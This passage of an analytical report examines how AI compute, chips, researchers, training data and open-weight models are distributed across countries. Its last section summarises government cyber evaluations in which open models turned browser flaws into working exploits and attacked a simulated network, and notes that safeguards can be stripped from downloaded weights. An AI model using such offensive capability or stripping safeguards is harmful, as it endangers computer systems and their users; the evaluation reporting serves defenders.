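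But the differences in value are fairly small. If a loss of 5.4% puts the United States behind India, the top five countries are within about nine percentage points of each other. A 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to a data centre's value, almost as much as the whole gap. Differences of this size can affect whether a buyer chooses Texas or Frankfurt, but they seem too small to explain why the United States has over 70% of the world's compute. The model starts with a buyer that already has chips and cash, and most such buyers are American.

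In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that by the third quarter of that year, the five hyperscalers would be investing more cash than their operations generated. To keep increasing investment at that pace, they would need money from lenders and outside investors.

### What the largest sites and training runs cost

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant. With the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI puts the total, including running costs, at about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the chips and other computing equipment last only three years.

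Two sites were close to this size in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 at 946. But Colossus 2 has more computing power. Epoch expects the cost of Colossus 2 to reach $58 billion by early 2027.

The computing power of the largest single site has also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site that opened two years from now with as much computing power as today's largest would have less than a tenth as much as the largest site at that time. Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of power in 2028, a little over twice the current record, though newer chips will do more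 computing per megawatt.

A single training run costs much less than the site because it uses the chips for only part of their life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the chips and energy used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, and found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

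Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Developers publish little about their newest models, so there may well have been larger runs since.

These figures cover only the final run, which follows many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of models it released. Epoch points out that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. This helps a given level of capability spread, but it does not help a developer who wants to be first.

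Total spending on compute, which includes running models for customers, is far higher. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

### Chinese chips

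The strongest argument for future dispersion is that China will make its own chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million), or 6% at the favourable end of Epoch's range. These figures leave out other chip designers in both countries, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's total production even lower, at 1–2% of America's in 2026.

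Huawei has trouble with both the logic and the memory in its chips. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Memory is the more urgent problem. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of all its chips this year will use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

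In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The gap is narrower for memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models than for training them. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

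The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of weaker chips. It has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, although builders started clearing its land in October 2023, sixteen months before work began on Colossus 2. In November 2026 it had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. China can supply the extra electricity, since it generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. Epoch estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, but this is the same $38 billion per gigawatt as a typical American site, so it may not be a good guide to what Huawei paid.

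On paper, Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, is still large enough to repeat a leading training run of 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30% of the chips' maximum speed, Colossus 2 would need about nine days to do as many operations as Grok 4's training took, and Horinger would need about four months. Software may make such a run harder in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

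### The Gulf and Europe

The Gulf states have energy and capital, and the UAE came first in the Carnegie model. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, counts announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. But the Carnegie ranking does not account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The war disrupted ports that bring in building materials, and Iran's military threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi. By one estimate, the cost of insuring $100 million of Gulf property against war rose to $5 million, nineteen times the previous cost.

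Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two outcomes. A short war that delayed construction by six months would leave the value of a UAE site 1.7% below that of an American one. A long war, with a one-year delay and higher insurance and building costs, would leave it 7.8% below and put the UAE sixth. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but would probably not derail construction worldwide. Even if all 8.5 gigawatts are built, they will make up just over 2% of the world total that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

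In the same forecast, Europe's share of world AI compute rises from about 5% now to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity grows throughout, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but the world total grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 373 in 2031.

A region's computing capacity can grow quickly while its share of the world total falls. Suppose the world has 150 gigawatts in 2028 and Europe has 12, which is 8%. By 2031 Europe adds 9 gigawatts and the rest of the world adds 214. Europe now has 21 gigawatts out of 373, or 5.6%. Its capacity has grown by 75%, but its share has fallen by almost a third. A region's share falls whenever it gets a smaller share of new capacity than it has of existing capacity. Europe got 4% of the new capacity and would have needed 8%, about 18 gigawatts, to keep its share.

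The forecast that Europe's share will temporarily rise to 8% may be optimistic. If the world had about 150 gigawatts in 2028, Europe would need to grow from 2 gigawatts to 12 in about two years to reach that share, and the forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced. Slow progress on the European Union's plan for "AI gigafactories" is another reason for doubt. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them in June 2025, but no construction had begun a year later. By comparison, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and had about 100,000 running by December.

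Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's computing capacity, China about 15%, and all countries outside the United States, China and Europe about 11%. These shares are measured in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips use more electricity for the same work. China has about 11% of the world's capacity today in gigawatts, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents.

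The forecast also includes a more ambitious path in which Europe reaches a 15% share by 2031. That would take about 56 gigawatts, nearly three times what Europe is otherwise expected to have. The extra capacity would probably not add to the world total, because chip factories are already working close to their limits, so most of Europe's gain would come out of the American share. Some of the new data centres would still belong to American companies, since part of the plan is to attract their investment.

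## Are researchers and data as concentrated as chips?

The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, and about 75% of the authors at the largest AI research conference work there. By that measure researchers are almost as concentrated as chips. But the US has seven times as much compute as China, while China has slightly more of the researchers.

### Where researchers study and work

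The NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) conference accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference. They treated the country of each author's first degree as the country of origin and recorded where the author now worked. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, had used it earlier for 2019 and 2022.

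| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | not given | 13% | 12% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree in China, share working there | about a third | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The two 2025 studies agree well, except on the share of authors who took a first degree in China, where they differ by six points. Sampling error may explain much of this difference. Co-authors often come from the same place, so 600 papers provide less information than 4,000 unrelated people would.

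The shares imply that China educated nearly all the researchers who work there, while the United States draws most of its researchers from abroad. Of all authors, 57% took a first degree in China, and 69% of those still work there, which is about 39% of the total. Since 41% of all authors work in China, roughly 97% of the authors working there also took their first degree there. The United States keeps 89% of its own graduates, but they make up only about 12% of all authors, or a third of those who work in the US. The other two-thirds took their first degree abroad. The Economist got a similar result by direct count, finding that about 35% of authors at American institutions have an American first degree and about as many have a Chinese one.

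Ma and Yang also report that the US had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These numbers appear to count everyone who has moved at any point in a career, not just in 2025. About 3,500 of the sampled authors work in the US and about 1,340 took their first degree there, a difference close to the reported net gain. The study's ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the US for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022, also appears to include moves from any year.

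Other countries together have about a quarter of the authors. South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates, and Europe keeps 60%. Two Singaporean universities are now among the twenty leading institutions. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the Carnegie ranking, and no Indian institution was in that ranking in 2022 or 2025.

The number of US-based authors almost certainly rose even as the US share fell from 46% to 34%, so the falling share does not mean that researchers are leaving the United States. The number rose if the total number of authors grew by more than about 36%, and submissions grew by 38% in 2025 alone, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

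Total headcounts differ even on which country is ahead. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the US, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article on the Carnegie study. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the United States first by a wide margin. The two probably count different people, since Digital Science works largely from publications, while Stanford's figure also includes developers, many of whom never publish. Digital Science's count also includes students, who make up 47% of China's researchers and about 30% of the West's. Without them, China's lead would fall from 3.6 to one to about 2.8 to one.

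### Who employs the people who train frontier models

Conference papers are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. Companies made more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to a news summary of the 2026 AI Index, but they publish less and less of their best work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. The Economist notes that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion. For both reasons, China's share of NeurIPS authors is larger than its share of the people who build the best models.

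No public census counts the people who have worked on leading AI models, but lists of contributors allow a rough estimate. The Economist found 483 contributors to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, including some marketing and design staff. DeepSeek's seven main papers list 356 authors in total. If a dozen leading developers each have a team of about that size, perhaps 5,000 people have worked on such models, a small group with very few employers. Much of these people's skill comes from practice on very large clusters, such as finding out why a run on tens of thousands of chips has gone wrong. People who have never had access to such a cluster can hardly practise solving these problems, though they can read about them.

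Many researchers at American employers come from China. A leaked list of the first staff of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory described half as Chinese. Only 15% of the listed GPT-5 contributors had a degree from a Chinese institution, though that list includes non-research staff, who probably lower the figure.

### Flows since the US visa changes

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Arrivals are therefore at 11% of their 2017 level, down from 55% a year earlier, so about half of the decline came in the last year. Some of the recent drop may not be real, because records of where people work tend to lag behind their moves. Fortune (2026) reported that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it as of April 2026.

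Employers must now pay $100,000 to apply for a new H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) describes engineers who went home because H-1B workers who lose their jobs have 60 days to find new ones. It is evidence of how the rules affect people, but it does not measure how many AI researchers have left. The fee began in September 2025, so it cannot explain a decline that began in 2017. A 2020 rule bars some Chinese graduate students, and Ma has called for its repeal.

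Most of the top Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 of whom had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at US institutions, a loss of about 2.3% a year. Ten worked for Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 now work for companies, more than half of them for the seven largest technology firms.

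The change is mainly among people who never leave China. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that about three-quarters of the Chinese authors in a NeurIPS study worked abroad. By 2025, fewer than a third did. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because many people return soon after graduating, whereas the 100 researchers in their study were already at American institutions and had published at the top conference.

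If fewer students arrive, American laboratories will notice only after some years, because a student who does not start a US doctorate in 2026 is one an American company cannot hire in 2031. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the Singaporean institute RSIS, expects star researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but students and mid-career engineers to do so less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning know-how that people pass on by working together.

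China has not made up for this by recruiting foreigners. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but it struggles to attract foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This fits the estimate that about 97% of China's NeurIPS authors took their first degree there. China can do without many foreign recruits as long as its own universities produce over half of the field's researchers.

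### Teams that formed in China

DeepSeek is the best-studied case of a strong team with little foreign training. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of DeepSeek's 356 authors for *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) and found affiliations for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had held a US affiliation at some point. In their earlier study of 223 authors, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), 24% had US ties, and most of these had spent only one year in the US.

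The evidence that DeepSeek's team is home-grown is weaker for its core staff. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them are known to have worked or studied solely in China. But The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, had a foreign degree. Both findings can be true, because the two studies may define the core differently and a researcher with only Chinese degrees may still have spent a year at a foreign laboratory. The 80 authors with US ties average 4,108 citations, compared with a median of 681 for the whole pool, although a few highly cited researchers can raise an average a great deal.

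Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, since most researchers in their sample with US experience are now in China. But everyone in that sample wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it cannot show how common leaving is. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better suited to that question, and only ten in 100 went to China.

But a few returnees can matter a lot. One of those ten is Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best with open weights. China seems to need only a handful of American-trained researchers, or perhaps none, to build a strong laboratory, so US visa and hiring rules mostly affect how many researchers the United States has.

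### Does compute attract researchers?

If researchers go where the chips are, they will concentrate in the same places, and a country without chips will lose its researchers too. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, names access to much more compute as one reason Chinese researchers move to the US, along with higher pay and talented colleagues. These reasons are hard to separate, because companies that can afford the most chips can also pay the highest salaries. The many researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left American universities for companies could have had any of these motives.

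National figures show little sign that computing power attracts researchers. American hyperscalers' share of world compute rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the US share of NeurIPS authors fell over roughly the same period. Young Chinese researchers who had moved home told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and family outweighed the long hours, though some still thought the American research environment was better.

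This evidence is less damaging to the idea than it looks. Compute should most strongly attract people who want to train very large models, and those people have stopped publishing. A researcher who can do good work with a few dozen chips has little reason to move to get access to a hundred thousand. Researchers may also need a certain amount of compute to do interesting work, beyond which more makes little difference to where they live. Chinese companies passed that amount some years ago, but most countries have not, so foreign compute probably attracts their researchers much more strongly.

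AI agents may now draw researchers more strongly to companies with large amounts of computing power, because a researcher who leaves gives up access to many AI assistants. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over a year of 240 working days, that is nearly $600,000, more than most universities pay any professor.

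### When compute does the research

The supply of human researchers would matter much less if AI could do their work. A developer could then add research labour by using more chips to run more copies of its model, so a country with more compute would in effect have more researchers, even if it had trained few people.

For example, suppose a Chinese laboratory has 300 researchers, and an American one has 200 but 3.5 times as much compute. If AI does the work of 10 people at the Chinese laboratory, it does the work of 35 at the American one, and the Chinese laboratory still leads, with the equivalent of 310 researchers to 235. The two are level at 340 when AI does the work of 40 people at the Chinese laboratory and 140 at the American one. If AI does the work of 1,000 people at the Chinese laboratory, the American one leads by 3,700 to 1,300, and the Chinese laboratory's 100 extra researchers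 make little difference.

The example leaves out experiments, which use the same chips. A laboratory that runs ten times as many AI researchers but no more experiments will have many ideas waiting to be tested, which is one reason to expect diminishing returns. Parrack's argument, published by the research group Forethought, allows for these diminishing returns. It holds that more compute speeds up research by letting a laboratory run both more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Parrack concludes that even if the leading US laboratory is only about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the US could slow down for safety and still keep pace with China on a fraction of its compute. The figure of 1.9 assumes that both sides have equally capable AI.

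Parrack considers several ways in which the advantage could shrink:

- **China pools its compute.** If the leading Chinese laboratory now has less than about 29% of China's chips (1/3.5), a pooled project would have more compute than the leading American laboratory, and the American lead in research speed would be gone unless American companies also pooled theirs.
- **Export controls fail while the US is going slowly.** If the Chinese laboratory's compute doubled, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.75. If speed rises with the square root of compute, the American laboratory would then be only about 1.3 times as fast.
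- **The US loses its lead by accident.** A country that deliberately stays just ahead may misjudge how far ahead it is.
- **China steals the results.** A spy who copies a model's weights or a laboratory's best methods gets the product of the research without doing it, and Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state.

Theft seems the most serious of these for research, because it would make a lead in research speed nearly worthless. It would reduce a lead in deployment less, since the thief would still need chips to run many copies of the stolen model.

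OpenAI's November figures suggest how far compute can already replace people. In October 2026, its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as fast. At the March rate, the limit would have been 1.3. Both limits are probably too high, because researchers presumably hand over the tasks that suit an agent, and they must also check the results. Longer projects are harder too, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

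In late 2026, compute makes good researchers more productive but does not yet replace them, so a country with plenty of chips and few researchers could not build a leading laboratory. Parrack's argument is mainly about the next few years. A success rate that doubles in seven months makes it plausible that compute will soon matter more than headcount, which would make China's advantage in graduates much less important. China would also find it harder to respond, because it can train more people without American permission but cannot easily get more chips.

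### Four kinds of training data

Whether data is concentrated depends on which kind one means. Modern models learn from four main kinds:

- public text and images from the web;
- collections that a developer licenses, such as news archives and books;
- records of how people use a product, for instance which answers they accept or correct;
- tasks written by experts, and training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result.

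**Public web text** is the data with the least concentrated ownership. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has copied large parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away, so a new developer can start from much the same raw text as an established one. Cleaned collections are also spreading. Dataset uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, grew fourfold between 2023 and 2025, according to the Stanford HAI report.

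Training data is very unevenly distributed across languages. English accounts for a little under half of Common Crawl's pages, and developers have often used an even higher share. In 2020, OpenAI reported that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. In 2023, Meta reported about 90% for Llama 2, with Chinese at 0.13%. These figures are old because developers have become more secretive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose even the size of their datasets, according to the AI Index summary.

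People in India and Nigeria also write a great deal of English, so a text's language does not show which country it came from. The best evidence on country of origin is Longpre and colleagues' *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which audited nearly 4,000 public datasets from organisations in 67 countries. It found that the number of languages and countries represented had grown, but that representation had not become significantly more balanced since 2013.

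**Licensed collections** belong to publishers and websites, mostly in rich countries, and are available to whoever pays. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for its content. That would be a lot for a university, but it is less than 1% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A developer that can afford the chips can usually afford the licences. Exclusive deals would be a greater obstacle, because other developers could not buy the data at any price.

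**Records of product use** are much harder to get. A company collects them from its own customers and has little reason to sell them. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that Google and Meta have far larger and more varied user bases around the world than their Chinese peers, which gives them insights those peers lack. This is an advantage, though a search engine's records differ from records of people working with a chatbot. A newcomer has neither until its first product is good enough to attract users.

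**Expert tasks and environments** can be made in one country and owned in another. Scale AI, an American company that sells such work, has recruited people in Kenya, the Philippines and many other countries, but the results belong to its customers, most of them American. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in 2025. Other suppliers exist, and a rival with money can commission similar tasks, so this kind of data is more of an expense than a barrier to entry. A newcomer can also get some of the benefit through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers.

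### Does data keep newcomers out?

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are good evidence that a developer does not need a large user base to build a competitive model. Both started in 2023 without one and had models close to the frontier within two years. Moonshot had to raise more than a billion dollars, and Chinese developers complain mostly about a shortage of chips and seldom about a shortage of text. Records of how people use products might matter more in future, as developers train agents to do office work and need to know how people in real jobs judge the results. There is little public evidence on this yet because companies keep such data secret.

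One reason AI models serve speakers of some languages badly is that developers use little of the available text in those languages. Llama 2's training text had about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.13%, or about 2.6 billion, were Chinese. The web contains vastly more Chinese than Meta used, so a developer who wanted a better Chinese model could collect more, as Chinese companies have done. Alibaba reported in 2025 that its Qwen3 models covered 119 languages and dialects.

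Developers can collect much less text in a language such as Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers but a small presence online, than in English. Models carry over some of what they learn in English to other languages, but their answers in languages with little online text tend to be worse, and they have less information about local law and customs. More chips do not supply the missing material, but broadcasters, courts and national archives may hold much of it, so a government with almost no compute may still have data that developers want.

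### How the three inputs compare

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, applied to countries' shares, shows that compute is more concentrated than researchers. The index is about 5,300 for compute, since 72² + 10² is 5,284 and the other countries add little. For researchers, it is about 2,900 by place of work, using the exact shares of 40.6% and 34.2% in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and about 3,400 by country of first degree. There is no such figure for data.

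| | Largest country's share | How concentrated | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | US, 72% | Most, by country and by owner | Least: chips need export licences, power and a building |
| Researchers | China, 41% of NeurIPS authors | Less by country, but frontier experience is with a few employers | Somewhat: people can leave within months, but few do |
| Data | Unknown | Least for public text, more for product records | Most: copying takes hours if the holder agrees |

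The ranking applies to frontier development. All three inputs are less scarce for building a model at a fixed capability level, such as that of the best 2023 models.

How easily an input moves also depends on who wants to move it. A government can attract researchers with visas and salaries, but it cannot easily make them stay, and a ban on leaving would discourage others from coming. It can order a company to keep its product records in the country, but it cannot recall text that is already public. It has the most control over chips, because it can refuse an export licence before they leave, and chips already in a data centre on its territory are very unlikely to move. A customer abroad can still use those chips over the internet within minutes, unless the owner or the government refuses.

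## How far have open models spread AI capability?

A country with few chips and few experienced researchers can still download a model someone else has trained. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It was about as capable as the best closed models of three months earlier. (Customers can use a closed model only through servers the developer controls.) Finished models have therefore spread much further than the chips that made them. What a country gains from them depends on what the developer published and what the country can run.

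### What an open release contains

To let others repeat its work, a developer would have to publish four things:

- the code that defines the network and trains it;
- the weights that came out of training;
- the training data;
- the training recipe, meaning how the developer cleaned and mixed the data, and the settings and order of the training stages.

Most models that people call open come with weights and enough code to run them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% to 39% of Hugging Face downloads. Some developers also attach conditions. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, under a custom licence, according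 to TechInformed.

Someone who has a model's weights can run the model, train it further on their own data, and remove its safeguards, but cannot build its successor or easily find out what data it was trained on. A country that relies on downloaded weights therefore stays at the same level of capability until a developer elsewhere publishes a better model.

### Where capable models come from

In a 2025 sample of 164 models that Akimitsu took from Epoch AI's data, Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68, and those from other countries 17. China and the United States together contribute about 4,040 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares (48.2² is about 2,320 and 41.5² about 1,720). The other 17 models would add about 6 points if each came from a different country and 107 if they all came from one.

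Akimitsu reports that this index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is weak because it is based on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives 5,539. If two of the leading country's models had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 4,930.

The rise up to 2025 is much better supported, and it came at the expense of countries other than China and the United States. Their share of models fell from at least 23% in 2023 to about 10% in 2025. The 2023 share is inferred from that year's index of 2,977, which is possible only if China and the United States together had no more than about 77% of models. With 90% between them, the index would be at least 4,050. Concentration by developer was much lower in 2025, with an index of about 490, equivalent to about twenty companies with equal shares.

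Akimitsu calls these frontier models, but 164 in one year is far more than could be among the best at any one time. Such counts usually include every model above a fixed threshold. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, for example, includes any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars or more. Grok 4 took about 5,000 times that much compute. The chart also assigns models to countries by the location of the researchers' institutions, so one model can count for several countries.

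Epoch AI found that since 2023, every model to lead its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American, although China releases more models above the threshold. The European Open Source AI Index describes open models as more of an international collaboration than closed ones. That may well be true of a list that counts every model equally, including small ones from universities.

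### How far behind the best open models are

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to count the days since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for releases since 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

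Others have used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models across several fields in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

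| Comparison | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general index | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Best American open model, same index | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| Best open models, Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models, length of tasks | September 2026 | about 4.4 | Mozilla |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
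| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Much of the variation in estimates of how far open models trail comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months older. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it had any results, included some that are not public, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. The private tests deserve more weight because public questions can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

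The counting method also makes the lag look short. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. It also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. For example, the best closed model might score 150 in August and a new one 154 in November. An open model that scores 151 the following March is four months behind by the usual count, which starts from the November release, but a smooth trend between the two closed models would have passed 151 in August.

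About half a year is probably the fairest single estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, though the lag on public tests is three months. Both figures compare released models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models are likely further behind the best model in existence.

The best open models are now Chinese, so the lag of Chinese models behind American ones is nearly the same as the lag of open models behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in a November essay in Freedom Frequency.

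It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months, but warned that this did not mean open models would soon match the large jumps closed models had made in April 2026. Barry's October estimate suggests they had not yet done so.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Fortune (2026) described it as equal to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and as months ahead of schedule. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a preliminary joint test of how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

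In one part of the test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. Mythos Preview had scored 57% when CAISI ran the same benchmark earlier that month. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

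The other part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes had also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum capability, so the ordinary versions would probably have done worse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Safeguards matter less for an open model, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

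Kimi K3 was therefore well short of Mythos at hacking. But people could now download a model that, once given initial access, could break into a small and poorly defended network without human help. This fixed-level kind of spread continued. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have open models of the same strength.

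### Why capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

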